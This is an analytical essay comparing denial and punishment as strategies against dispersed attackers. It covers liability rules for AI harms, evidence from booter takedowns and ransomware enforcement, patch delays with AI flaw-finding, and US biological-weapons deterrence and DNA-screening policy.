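Liability law can make someone other than the attacker pay for an attack. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and originated defensive accelerationism, considers four groups that could be liable when an AI system causes catastrophic harm: its users, the deployers who offer it as a service, its developers, and the owners of any equipment it takes over.

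Buterin thinks liability on users best aligns incentives, because the user decides what the AI does. It also gives companies the least reason to spy on customers or lock out whole regions. A user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, but he replies that the average customer is neither, so developers would still want to sell products that keep customers out of legal trouble. This is a good answer for accidents, which are closer to Buterin's main concern, but a weaker one for deliberate attacks, because a customer who wants to cause harm is not looking for a safe product.

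Deployers and developers have more money and considerable influence over how safe a model is. Buterin supports making them liable on the principle that people who control what they build should have to use some of that control for public purposes. They can escape this obligation by choosing to build something they do not control.

His most unusual suggestion is to make owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every owner of a computer network or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it. In the earlier example of ten firms sharing a network, the smallest firm refused to spend 30 on security because it would save only 20 on average, although its neglect cost the other nine a combined average of 450. If it had to pay for even a fortieth of that harm, about 11, security would save it about 31 on average, and it would buy the protection.

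Liability may not have this effect if the small firm can't pay for all the damage. A breach would cost the other nine firms 900 in total, but suppose the small firm could pay only 15 before going bankrupt. With a 50% chance of a breach, its expected liability is 7.5. This raises the value of protection to the firm to only 27.5, less than the price of 30, so the firm doesn't buy it.

Similar reasoning applies to the makers of insecure products. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2020), in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security*, argue that requiring manufacturers to close security holes is more efficient than leaving them open and prosecuting attackers later. They also show why it can be hard to decide which manufacturer should pay. Rowhammer is a flaw that lets an attacker change data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby data. The makers of memory chips and the makers of the controllers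 that run them could both have fixed it, and each could say the job was the other's.

An industry standards body that included both groups and large customers eventually adopted an optional protection, which attackers could overwhelm by targeting many parts of the memory at once. Pressure on manufacturers can therefore produce a weak defence, especially if they can satisfy the rule with a token effort.

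### Insurance against catastrophe

Esvelt proposes liability for anyone who discloses a virus capable of causing a pandemic, or a way to make one more harmful, even if somebody else misuses the information. The liability would apply only above a high threshold, such as ten million deaths. Institutions would have to insure against this liability, so professional risk analysts would estimate the danger and add it to the cost of the research.

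Insurance makes the threat more credible because the institution pays the premium every year, whether or not a catastrophe happens. Suppose the cover is $10 billion and a project has a 1% annual chance of leading to a catastrophe, the figure Esvelt uses for each identified virus. A fair premium would be about $100 million a year. Most laboratories would choose different research, so a terrorist would have no results to copy.

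No insurer could cover the full cost of a major pandemic, so Esvelt suggests capping the cover at a large fraction of the insurer's assets. The cap matters less for very dangerous projects than for moderately dangerous ones. If each of ten million deaths is valued at $1 million, the total loss is $10 trillion, a thousand times a cover of $10 billion. A project with a one in 100,000 annual chance of causing that loss causes an expected $100 million of harm a year, but its premium would be only $100,000, which a well-funded laboratory might simply pay. Insurers would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

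### Harm to honest customers

An intermediary will refuse too many honest customers if it is penalized for every attacker it serves but not for the honest customers it refuses. Suppose a platform has a million customers, 100 of them attackers, and pays a $10,000 penalty for each attacker it serves. It can buy a screen that rejects 90% of attackers and 1% of honest customers. The platform will adopt the screen because it saves $900,000 in penalties, while turning away about 10,000 honest customers costs the platform only $500,000 if each brings in a profit of $50.

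If losing access costs each of those honest people $200, they lose another $2 million, which does not appear in the platform's accounts. The total cost to society is $2.5 million, so the screen is worthwhile only if each rejected attacker would have done more than about $28,000 of harm. That condition is very easy to meet for a supplier of dangerous pathogens, but may not be for a bank or a general-purpose AI service. Buterin lists surveillance and the closing of people's bank accounts among the likely side effects of placing liability far from the user.

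A right of appeal and a penalty for unjustified refusals would help, though both make screening more expensive. Another option is to punish an intermediary only if it ignores a specific warning. This spares honest customers but lets each attacker operate until somebody complains, which is too late if a single attack could be catastrophic.

### Other suppliers and free copies

Attackers need only one willing supplier. Members of an industry group that screens orders for synthetic DNA supply an estimated 80% of the market, but Esvelt points out that customers can easily find companies outside the group. Punishing members who screen badly might drive some to leave. He therefore wants governments to require screening of every order placed or filled within their borders.

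Attackers don't need an ongoing supplier for software they can copy. If an attacker downloads an AI model and runs it at home, there is no deployer to refuse service. A government can still punish the developer who released the model, which may discourage later releases, but it cannot recall the copies. Buterin considers the problem manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. His argument applies to catastrophes that only the most powerful models could cause, but less powerful models are enough for many attacks.

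Holding the owners of equipment liable avoids this weakness because, however an attacker obtains the software, he has to use it against computers or a laboratory whose owner a court can find. But that owner is often a victim of the attack too, and may be a hospital that cannot afford either the damages or better security.

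## Evidence from cybercrime

Cybercrime is probably the best available test of denial and punishment against scattered attackers. The tools are cheap, there are many attackers, and defenders have tried both strategies for years. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) also points out that researchers can measure online attacks more completely than most other crimes. But most of these attackers want money or amusement, so the results may not apply to people who want to kill.

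### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell such attacks to people with no technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined how police action affected this market. They used decoy servers to count attacks, and checked their counts against the running totals that booters publish on their sites. They then used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the season and the rising trend. In five periods, attacks fell significantly below the estimate. The last column below multiplies the size of each fall by its duration.

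| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks avoided, in weeks of expected activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website HackForums closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| A court sentences a man over the Mirai attack network, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
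| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three people, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Closing a marketplace or many booters at once had a longer effect than taking down the largest booter alone. The HackForums closure also took very few resources. A phone call between the site's owner and an FBI agent prompted it, although arrests and a record-breaking attack had already drawn attention to the forum.

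The largest fall in attacks followed the Mirai sentence, but Collier and colleagues attribute little of it to the sentence. Attacks fell by 47% in Poland and 31% in the United States but did not change significantly in Russia or France, and other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. They conclude that publicised court cases have no consistent effect. This agrees with the research on ordinary crime, but it is a weak test of severe punishment because neither sentence in the table sent anybody to prison. One was suspended, and the other was home confinement and community service.

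The researchers found the drops first and then matched them to news events, so a coincidence could look like an effect. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely in some cases. The Webstresser takedown reduced attacks in the United States and several European countries but had no significant effect in Russia, which rarely extradites its citizens. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

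Some customers moved to another booter. The FBI's action in December 2018 closed two of the three largest, and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same action using traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction. One booter quickly reopened at a new address.

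### Larger takedowns

In December 2022 the FBI tried again on a larger scale, seizing 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake booters to attract the displaced customers, who registered and then saw a warning. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the larger aim was to make customers worry that the police might be running the next booter they joined.

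Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police to choose targets, found that attacks fell by 20–40% after the first seizure but recovered within about six weeks. This drop may overstate the effect, since attacks often dip around Christmas. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more addresses, with no significant effect on attacks. All the affected booters came back, half of them within two days.

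The first wave hurt the booters more than it reduced the total number of attacks. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned, and the rest came back on new sites that drew 80–90% fewer visits. Some operators told customers that the work had become too risky. But the two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both waves, and new small booters made up for the losses.

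Most customers made little effort to hide. Fewer than 3% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which conceal a visitor's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Police could probably have identified many of these people, but they tend to pursue operators instead because they believe most customers are minors. A customer's chance of punishment, q, is therefore low partly because police choose to pursue operators, and not only because attribution is difficult.

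Police have since begun to contact customers in large numbers. In an operation across 21 countries in April 2026, they sent over 75,000 warnings, arrested four people and took down 53 web addresses, according to Europol figures in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. Warnings can reach far more people than the courts could handle, so it matters whether they work.

### Warning advertisements

The first evidence was encouraging. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning young people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks had been rising in both Britain and the United States. During the campaign, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to roughly zero, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the advertisements stopped. The campaign cost only a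 few thousand pounds, which would be very good value if it paused the growth in attacks for seven or eight months.

Later campaigns did not clearly repeat this success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using data on more than two million attacks. It compared these countries with six similar ones that had no campaign, and the short-term results were mixed. An effect may have been hidden because some of the later advertisements also covered other kinds of hacking, and because many attacks on a country come from abroad, where nobody sees its advertisements. In one set of records, only 48% of attacks on the Netherlands had originated there.

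In the decision rule, a warning may raise the attacker's estimate of the chance of punishment without changing the true chance. Collier and colleagues doubt that this explains the British result. Booter customers had assured one another that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal, and the advertisements may have worked by contradicting that belief. If so, advertisements should discourage newcomers most and have very little effect on professional criminals, who know that extortion is illegal.

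By the time of the 2022 takedowns, people on HackForums no longer seemed to think booting was legal, and more of them expected arrest. Attacks worldwide still recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that this community was no longer a major source of customers, so its members' growing caution may have had little effect on the total number of attacks.

The price of an attack may matter as much as the risk of arrest. Some booters sell a month of unlimited attacks for about $20, so each further attack costs a subscriber nothing. Raising the price of a subscription, or making one harder to buy, affects whether people subscribe in the first place. For example, when PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

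### Ransomware after LockBit

Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's files, or do both, and demand money. They are more professional than booter customers and earn far more. In February 2024 an international police operation called Cronos seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the most prolific group. LockBit resurfaced within a week and later made a comeback. But it named fewer victims each quarter in 2026, and by the third quarter it was no longer among the ten largest groups.

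The immediate effect on ransomware as a whole was small. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, counted 1,512 incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024, a fall of about 2%. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimates that payments fell by more. The table combines its estimates from ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

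| Year | Payments traced | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 64% |
| 2025 | $820 million | 28% |

The last payment figure will probably rise, because Chainalysis revises its totals as it traces more payments. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. Total payments fell by about a fifth after 2023 and then roughly levelled off, even though far fewer victims paid. Among those who did, the median payment rose by 368% in 2025 to nearly $60,000.

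Operation Cronos may have contributed to the fall in 2024, but these figures cannot show how much was due to the operation and how much to victims' growing refusal to pay, which is a form of denial. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a report by a firm that handles such incidents, explains that refusal has become easier because victims who can restore their systems would be paying for little more than a promise to delete the stolen data, which nobody can verify. In 2026, leaked chat logs from one group identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

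Extortion may remain profitable even when most victims refuse to pay. Coveware reports that nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment, and that the average payment in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million. If one victim in five pays that much, an attack brings in $200,000 on average. An attacker who spends $20,000 on each attack and faces no risk of punishment would lose money only if fewer than 2% of victims paid. Coveware's clients are probably larger than the typical victim, so the real average payment is likely lower, but with one victim in five paying, it would have to be below $100,000 for this attacker to lose money.

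Ransomware groups publicly named a record number of victims between July and September 2026. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 (Davison 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). A separate count by the research firm Comparitech found 2,627, also a record (Coker 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

These counts are an imperfect measure of attacks. Groups often publish a victim's name to pressure one that has not paid, so refusals can raise the count. In the extreme case where groups named only the victims who refused, a fall in the share of victims who pay from 64% to 28% would double the number of names without any more attacks. Groups may also exaggerate. The counts are therefore weaker evidence of growing crime than they seem, but nothing in them suggests that police action or refusal to pay has driven many attackers out of the business.

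The market has also become much harder to police. Check Point counted 117 active groups in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second, and 42 had never named a victim before. The ten largest groups accounted for 71% of victims in the first quarter and 49% in the third. Qilin, the largest, named 366 victims, or 13%. Even if police had eliminated Qilin before the quarter began, they would have prevented at most about one attack in eight, and fewer if its members had joined other groups. Some of the new groups probably belong to experienced criminals, so the number of criminals may have grown less than the number of groups. But investigating one group now addresses a smaller share of the attacks, which worsens enforcement swamping.

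### Defences that remove a class of attack

Some defences work against every criminal who relies on a particular weakness. A router shipped with a unique password is safe from anyone who tries a list of standard passwords. With a second login check, such as a physical security key, a stolen password is not enough to log in. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent many of the memory-handling mistakes that have long been a major source of serious flaws.

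Many denial-of-service attacks depend on messages with a false return address, which internet providers can refuse to forward. Vu and colleagues think that industry efforts against false addresses since 2021, together with takedowns and warnings, have helped hold back the growth of the market for these attacks. But a provider that filters these messages mostly protects other providers' customers, so it has the same weak incentive as the buyer of a hidden car tracker. Booters have also adapted. From March 2019, after the FBI's first large takedown, the attack totals they reported kept growing while attacks that used false addresses levelled off, probably because booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers.

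Ransomware groups can likewise avoid a strong technical defence by deceiving people. A law firm whose software has no flaws can still lose its clients' files if a partner believes a fraudulent caller. In late 2026 Coveware warned senior partners at American law firms that several groups were contacting them directly by telephone and email, without using any software flaw. It predicted that most of the country's 100 largest law firms would be affected. The forecast deserves some caution, because Coveware sells help with such incidents and admits that its warning is meant to frighten.

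Most ransomware groups do not seem very particular about their victims. Davison reports Check Point's assessment that accessibility and opportunity matter more than a preference for any industry. When some firms close one route, attackers may therefore move to firms that have left it open. Secure defaults are very useful against this displacement because they let a manufacturer protect every new customer at once, including those who would never have changed a setting themselves.

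### The delay between a patch and its installation

Organisations can take a long time to install a patch. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware in March 2017, two months before WannaCry spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain. Cleaning up machines after an infection can take even longer. Vu and colleagues note that millions of computers remained infected with the Conficker worm years after defenders had cut it off from its controllers, and that many routers were still compromised two years after another network, VPNFilter, was disrupted.

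The number of organisations exposed to an attack depends on how quickly defenders install a patch compared with how quickly attackers exploit the flaw. Suppose 10,000 organisations need a patch, and each month half of those without it install it. If attackers start using the flaw after a month, 5,000 organisations are still exposed, but if they start after a week, about 8,400 are. To bring the number back to 5,000, defenders would have to patch four times as fast, so that half of the organisations had the patch within the first week.

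AI models that find software flaws in large numbers make this last step harder. A hospital whose staff can test and install 20 updates a month can keep up when its suppliers release 15. If better flaw-finding raises that to 45, the backlog grows by 25 every month, even though more of the hospital's software could be made safe than before. Like a police force during a crime wave, the hospital has fixed capacity and does best to deal with the most dangerous cases first.

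The number of updates matters more here than the number of flaws, because a single update can repair hundreds of flaws. A web browser that updates itself may need nobody's attention, so finding more flaws in it is almost entirely good for its users. Finding more flaws can be bad for the owner of a medical scanner that must be taken out of service for each update, or of an old router whose maker has gone out of business. Finding flaws in bulk is therefore likely to widen the security gap between well-maintained and neglected equipment.

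### Giving defenders a head start

An AI developer can try to help defenders by giving them a flaw-finding model before releasing it to the public. The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts. Suppose software makers need one month to find and fix a set of flaws, and each month after that, half of the organisations that still lack the patch install it.

| Months before attackers have an equally good model | Organisations still exposed, out of 10,000 |
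|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 1,250 |
| 6 | About 310 |

In this example, a head start of one month does not help, because the patch is only just ready by then. The next few months help a lot, and each month after that helps less. The developer does not control how long the head start lasts. It ends when a rival releases a comparable model or somebody publishes one that anyone can download.

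The calculation also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the patch. Releasing a patch can alert them to the flaw it repairs, so organisations slow to install it may be in more danger than before. It also matters which defenders get access first. Large software companies are the obvious choice, since a repair to widely used software protects millions of people. But if only they get early access, the makers of specialised hospital or factory software will start looking for flaws at the same time as the attackers.

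Early access to AI tools had not visibly reduced attacks by October 2025. In *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center report published that month, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) judged that AI's net effect on attack and defence was unclear. The ransomware counts a year later show no sign of a reduction either, but they do not show how many attacks began with an unpatched flaw, so patching could have improved while criminals relied more on deception.

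### The case for adding accountability

Siebens and Pytlak argue that governments have relied too heavily on denial. They accept that defence and resilience are essential but think both deter less than policymakers usually assume. As evidence, they cite the high volume of hostile activity, including Microsoft's figure of 600 million attacks a day against its customers. In their view, better defences have not discouraged attackers, who face few consequences.

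They propose that governments hold attackers accountable by saying which acts they will punish, agreeing on standards of evidence for naming attackers, and responding together with measures such as sanctions and indictments. They think this depends mainly on political resolve, since private companies can help identify attackers but only governments can punish them. They also want governments to help with one another's investigations and stop criminals from operating on their territory.

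The volume of attempts is weak evidence that denial fails as a defence, because Microsoft reports having blocked those 600 million attacks and a failed attempt does little harm. It is better evidence that denial fails to deter attackers when attempts are almost free, and the report is probably right on that point.

More punishment would not necessarily deter attackers. Siebens and Pytlak acknowledge that attackers still operate with relative impunity, even though governments have recently made more use of sanctions and public accusations. They blame inconsistency, and a more consistent policy might work better. But the effects of the booter takedowns lasted only weeks, even though the takedowns were unusually well coordinated, and LockBit's decline left room for dozens of other groups. Microsoft funded the project and has an interest in whether governments put more pressure on attackers or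 on the makers of insecure software, although the report also recommends designing products to be secure.

The argument for deterrence by punishment is stronger when the attacker is a government than when it is a criminal. A state can read another state's declared limits, has interests that sanctions can damage, and expects to deal with the same opponents for decades. A teenager who has paid $20 to interrupt someone's game has probably never heard of those limits. But even states hesitate to punish each other severely for espionage, because they all spy and do not want the same treatment.

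American policy has distinguished between these problems for some time. A report that followed a 2017 order by President Trump set two goals, to keep the United States free of cyberattacks serious enough to count as a use of force and to reduce lesser attacks substantially and permanently. Siebens and Pytlak write that the vast majority of hostile acts fall far below the use-of-force threshold, while lesser attacks are constant. One would expect this pattern if threats of retaliation restrained the few states capable of the worst attacks but hardly affected everyone else, although states may also hold back for other reasons.

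Many governments have responded by spending more on defence, resilience and "persistent engagement", which means continually disrupting opponents' operations instead of waiting to retaliate. Some in Washington still want to threaten punishment. In 2025 a draft of the annual US defence bill told the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy for credibly deterring cyberattacks, especially those on infrastructure that the armed forces depend on. Limiting the threat to such targets makes it more believable, because investigators could concentrate on a few serious cases. But it would leave ordinary businesses and hospitals to depend mostly on their own defences and those built into the products they buy.

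## Biological attack as a test of both strategies

A country can survive thousands of successful ransomware attacks a year, but one deliberate pandemic could kill millions of people. The attacker might be a zealot who wants mass death and does not fear punishment. Denial therefore has to work much better against biological attack than against most crime, and punishment is less useful. Punishment still features prominently in American policy, partly because states might use biological weapons too.

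### A plan built on denial

*Delay, Detect, Defend* is the fullest plan that relies mainly on denial. In it, Esvelt sorts possible attackers by how they respond to threats. He counts fewer than 15 powerful nations and fewer than ten rogue states, and thinks threats can deter all of them. He estimates that there are more than 1,000 extremists and more than 1,000 zealots, who are harder to deter, though most of them lack the skills for a biological attack.

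"Delay" means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from spreading until better defences are ready. Esvelt proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, to prohibit the small group of experiments that would show that a virus could cause a pandemic. He would also make research institutions insure against catastrophe and require suppliers to screen every order for synthetic DNA. He estimates that secure, universal screening could cut unauthorised access more than 100-fold.

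Such a cut would greatly reduce the risk, but perhaps only for a time. Esvelt's figures were 30,000 skilled people and a 1% annual chance of an attack with any virus publicly known to be capable of causing a pandemic. If screening left only 300 people with access, and they were no more dangerous than the rest, the chance would fall to 0.01%, but it would return to 1% if the number of skilled people then grew 100-fold. The 300 would probably be more determined or better funded than average, which would make the reduction smaller.

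"Detect" means sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft, and looking for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. This can reveal a new disease, including one that, like HIV, spreads for years before people fall ill. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means catching it when it is one-eighth the size.

"Defend" means preventing infection by giving essential workers better respirators and using ventilation and germicidal light in shared buildings. Esvelt gave these estimates in 2022.

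| Measure | Estimated cost | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing wastewater at all 328 US ports of entry | Under $1 billion a year | Number of sites |
| A basic global network at major air hubs | As little as tens of millions of dollars a year | Number of sites |
| Respirators for essential workers, one-seventh of the population | Under $300 per person | Number of workers |
| Germicidal lamps at 2022 prices | $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres | Floor area |

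None of these costs depends directly on the number of attackers, which is the plan's main attraction when many people can attack. The respirator estimate could mean $300 for each essential worker in the United States, or about $15 billion, or $300 for each resident, or about $100 billion. Even the larger sum is much less than a severe pandemic would cost.

### Why barriers come before vaccines

Esvelt ranks physical barriers above vaccines mainly because vaccines arrive too late. Scientists can now design one within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take much longer. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Esvelt co-wrote, reports that developing Covid-19 vaccines and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days. The US government has since set a target of 130 days from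 sequencing a virus to making a vaccine widely available. The Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing, so even a programme that met the target would have missed much of that wave.

A vaccine also protects against only one disease or family of diseases, and for some, such as HIV, scientists have never managed to make one. A good air filter removes infectious particles whichever pathogen they carry. Esvelt still wants governments to invest in vaccines, but criticizes an American preparedness plan for assigning more than two-thirds of its requested funds to biomedicine.

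Existing masks do not protect workers well enough against repeated exposure. Gopal and colleagues report that N95 masks blocked 79–90% of coronavirus particles when people wore them correctly and 57–86% when they wore them loosely. Suppose an unprotected worker has a 10% chance of infection each day, and a mask reduces that by 85%, to 1.5%. Over 100 days, the worker would still have a 78% chance of infection. A respirator that cut the daily risk by 99.9% would reduce the 100-day risk to about 1%.

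Essential workers come first because the rest of the population can stay at home only while food, water, power and policing continue. People in those jobs make up about 4.6% of the US population, or just over 10% with healthcare and critical manufacturing included. They also have to trust the equipment, because staff who stay home out of fear disrupt a power station as much as staff who are ill.

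Cleaner air could protect everyone else without requiring them to do anything, and few other defences are as useful once an attack has got through. It does not have to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and ventilation and lamps block 80% of transmission. Each would then infect 0.6 others on average, and the outbreak would die out after about 2.5 infections per initial case, including that case. A hundred attacks would do roughly a hundred times the harm of one, but none would become a pandemic.

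When Esvelt wrote, the lamps' short-wavelength ultraviolet light clearly killed germs and seemed safe in the available studies, but nobody had tested how far it reduces transmission between people. He expects employers to pay for the lamps because common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or roughly $2,000 per worker. That was optimistic at 2022 lamp prices. If ten people share 100 square metres, their infections cost $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of them to pay for themselves. At a tenth of the price, preventing 5–10% would be enough. Esvelt hopes LEDs will make the lamps cheaper, but their efficiency would first have to rise at least fiftyfold.

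### Denial against states

Christine Parthemore and Andy Weber (2021), of the Council on Strategic Risks in Washington, apply denial to hostile governments in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. They argue that the United States should become so good at stopping outbreaks that these governments see no point in causing one. They would combine early warning with rapid tests, protective equipment and fast vaccine development. Covid-19 convinced them that the technology was ready, even though the government had used it badly. South Korea developed one test in two weeks, and American vaccines took about 11 months from discovery to approval instead of the usual ten years or more.

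They also want potential attackers to see these defences. From 2011 to 2015 the United States and South Korea held exercises called Able Response, partly to make North Korea doubt that a biological attack would be worthwhile. North Korea has not made such an attack, but it may never have intended to. Denial seems more likely to deter a government than an isolated individual, because a government usually wants a military or political result that a good defence can prevent.

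Eleven months is far too slow by Esvelt's standard. The two plans disagree less than this suggests, because Parthemore and Weber partly want to keep armed forces working, and a commander can isolate, test and vaccinate troops more easily than a government can do the same for a whole population. They also think antibiotics and widespread vaccination could greatly reduce the harm from anthrax, which does not spread from person to person.

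Parthemore and Weber would stop using nuclear threats to deter biological attack, because they consider such threats risky and less effective than denial. They still leave some role for punishment, since they count the "risk of retaliation" among the reasons an attacker would hold back.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in an essay for Paxton's collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) that this strategy could backfire, because claiming strong defences while having weak ones invites enemies to develop biological weapons. Credible denial needs the public's cooperation as well as good technology, and Covid-19 showed that the United States could not count on that cooperation. In 2024, as bird flu spread among American cattle, officials said manufacturers could produce 125 million doses of vaccine within 130 days. At two doses each, that would protect about 62 million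 people, less than a fifth of the population.

Her objection is weaker where the defence already exists. The United States advertises its smallpox vaccine stockpile, which Esvelt puts at 300 million doses. An enemy who hears of it has good reason to believe a smallpox attack would achieve little. The enemy does not learn from it how well the country would handle an unfamiliar disease.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather publicise how difficult biological weapons are to develop, a policy she calls dissuasion. Under the decision rule this is still denial, because it aims to change the attacker's estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed and what an attempt would require. She cites a 1999 memo in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed these weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The memo is a good reason for officials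 to avoid exaggerated warnings, though it is hard to argue for a large defence budget without describing the danger.

### The American framework

The US government's recent thinking gives more weight to punishment. National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), which drew on interviews and two expert workshops, found that the United States lacked a complete strategy for deterring biological attack. According to Tune, the framework organises the response under three headings. "Prepare & Mitigate" covers training and disease surveillance, and "Threat Reduction" covers limits on access to pathogens and expertise. Both are mostly forms of denial. The third, "Attribute & Hold Accountable", calls for using artificial intelligence and cooperation between agencies to stop states and other attackers from remaining anonymous.

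At the launch in March, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for biological defence policy, said that anyone who used such weapons "will regret their choice". The panel at the event mainly discussed a "denial defense", so the framework adds punishment to denial and does not replace denial.

DiEuliis and Giordano, who want to add disruption to the list of strategies, make the stronger claim that the spread of biotechnology weakens denial when a government relies on denial alone. They argue, without giving figures, that as more small states, groups and skilled individuals gain access to the technology, the threats become too many and too varied for defences to manage.

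Their claim is convincing for defences that each work against one disease. If the list of plausible threats grew from ten to 1,000, no government could afford a stockpile of vaccine for each. The claim is much less convincing for respirators, ventilation and sequencing, which work against many diseases. Some of the remedies they propose would work less well than these against a large number of threats. Intelligence officers have to find each secret project before they can disrupt it, so ten times as many projects require roughly ten times as much work.

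Esvelt's numbers are also open to question, because people with the relevant skills may still fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that most past weapons programmes failed. Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists, but achieved nothing with biological weapons in six years. Iraq's government had far greater resources, but achieved little in two decades. She blames a shortage of practical experience, interference by leaders, and secrecy that kept specialists from helping one another.

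These failures are good evidence that materials and published information are not enough, but they do not show how many people could succeed today. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2024 that language models provide information but not practical laboratory skill, and models have become much more capable since. A low success rate is also less reassuring as the number of attempts grows. If only one in 100 of Esvelt's 30,000 people could succeed, that would still be 300 people, compared with the 23 countries that Paxton's collection lists as having had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme since 1915.

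### What attribution can add

Genetic attribution means examining an engineered organism's DNA for signs of who designed it. Researchers have used machine learning to match designs with their likely makers, and Bradshaw, one of Esvelt's co-authors, ran a data-science competition in 2020 to improve the technique. A related idea is to mark designs in advance. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has shown that it can watermark AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, which could help DNA suppliers check where a design came from.

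A match with a laboratory mainly gives investigators a lead, and they then need intelligence and ordinary police work to establish who was responsible. Matching is also likely to reveal more about established laboratories, whose earlier work is available for comparison, than about an unknown individual.

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher writing in Paxton's collection, gives a rare estimate of attribution's potential effect. He thinks it could reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%. He guesses that about half the motive for developing these weapons is the chance to attack in secret, and that attribution could remove at most half of that. He expects better intelligence on secret programmes to do more, because it can also deter states that want the weapons for open threats.

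The estimate is about states, and Lewis is less hopeful about terrorists. Attribution does little to deter groups that want credit for their attacks, as terrorist groups usually do, and an individual attacker may not care about being caught or killed.

He does not assume that investigators will stay ahead of states that try to hide, but hiding still costs the attacker money and may make the weapon less effective, an effect he calls "deterrence by difficulty". Punishment must also follow, and Amanda Moodie Muldowney, in the same collection, warns that sanctions, tribunals and UN Security Council action are likely to be slow, and that a victim may be reluctant to admit what has happened. A powerful country may retaliate on secret evidence, but a weaker one needs better proof because it has to persuade others.

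### The rules on DNA screening

American rules on screening DNA orders have changed direction several times. They began as voluntary guidance in 2010 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal funding for life-science research (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff complained in a letter (2026) that it was unclear whether a new version existed.

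The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. It will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal Science. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from approved suppliers, who must verify customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences. Esvelt welcomed the policy as a start.

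It falls well short of the universal screening he proposed in 2022. It applies only in the United States and only to people with federal funding, which most of the lone attackers he worries about presumably lack. The rules cover new machines but only encourage manufacturers to replace or buy back those already in use. The bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the agency in charge will have enough money to do its work on time. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the rules to all customers.

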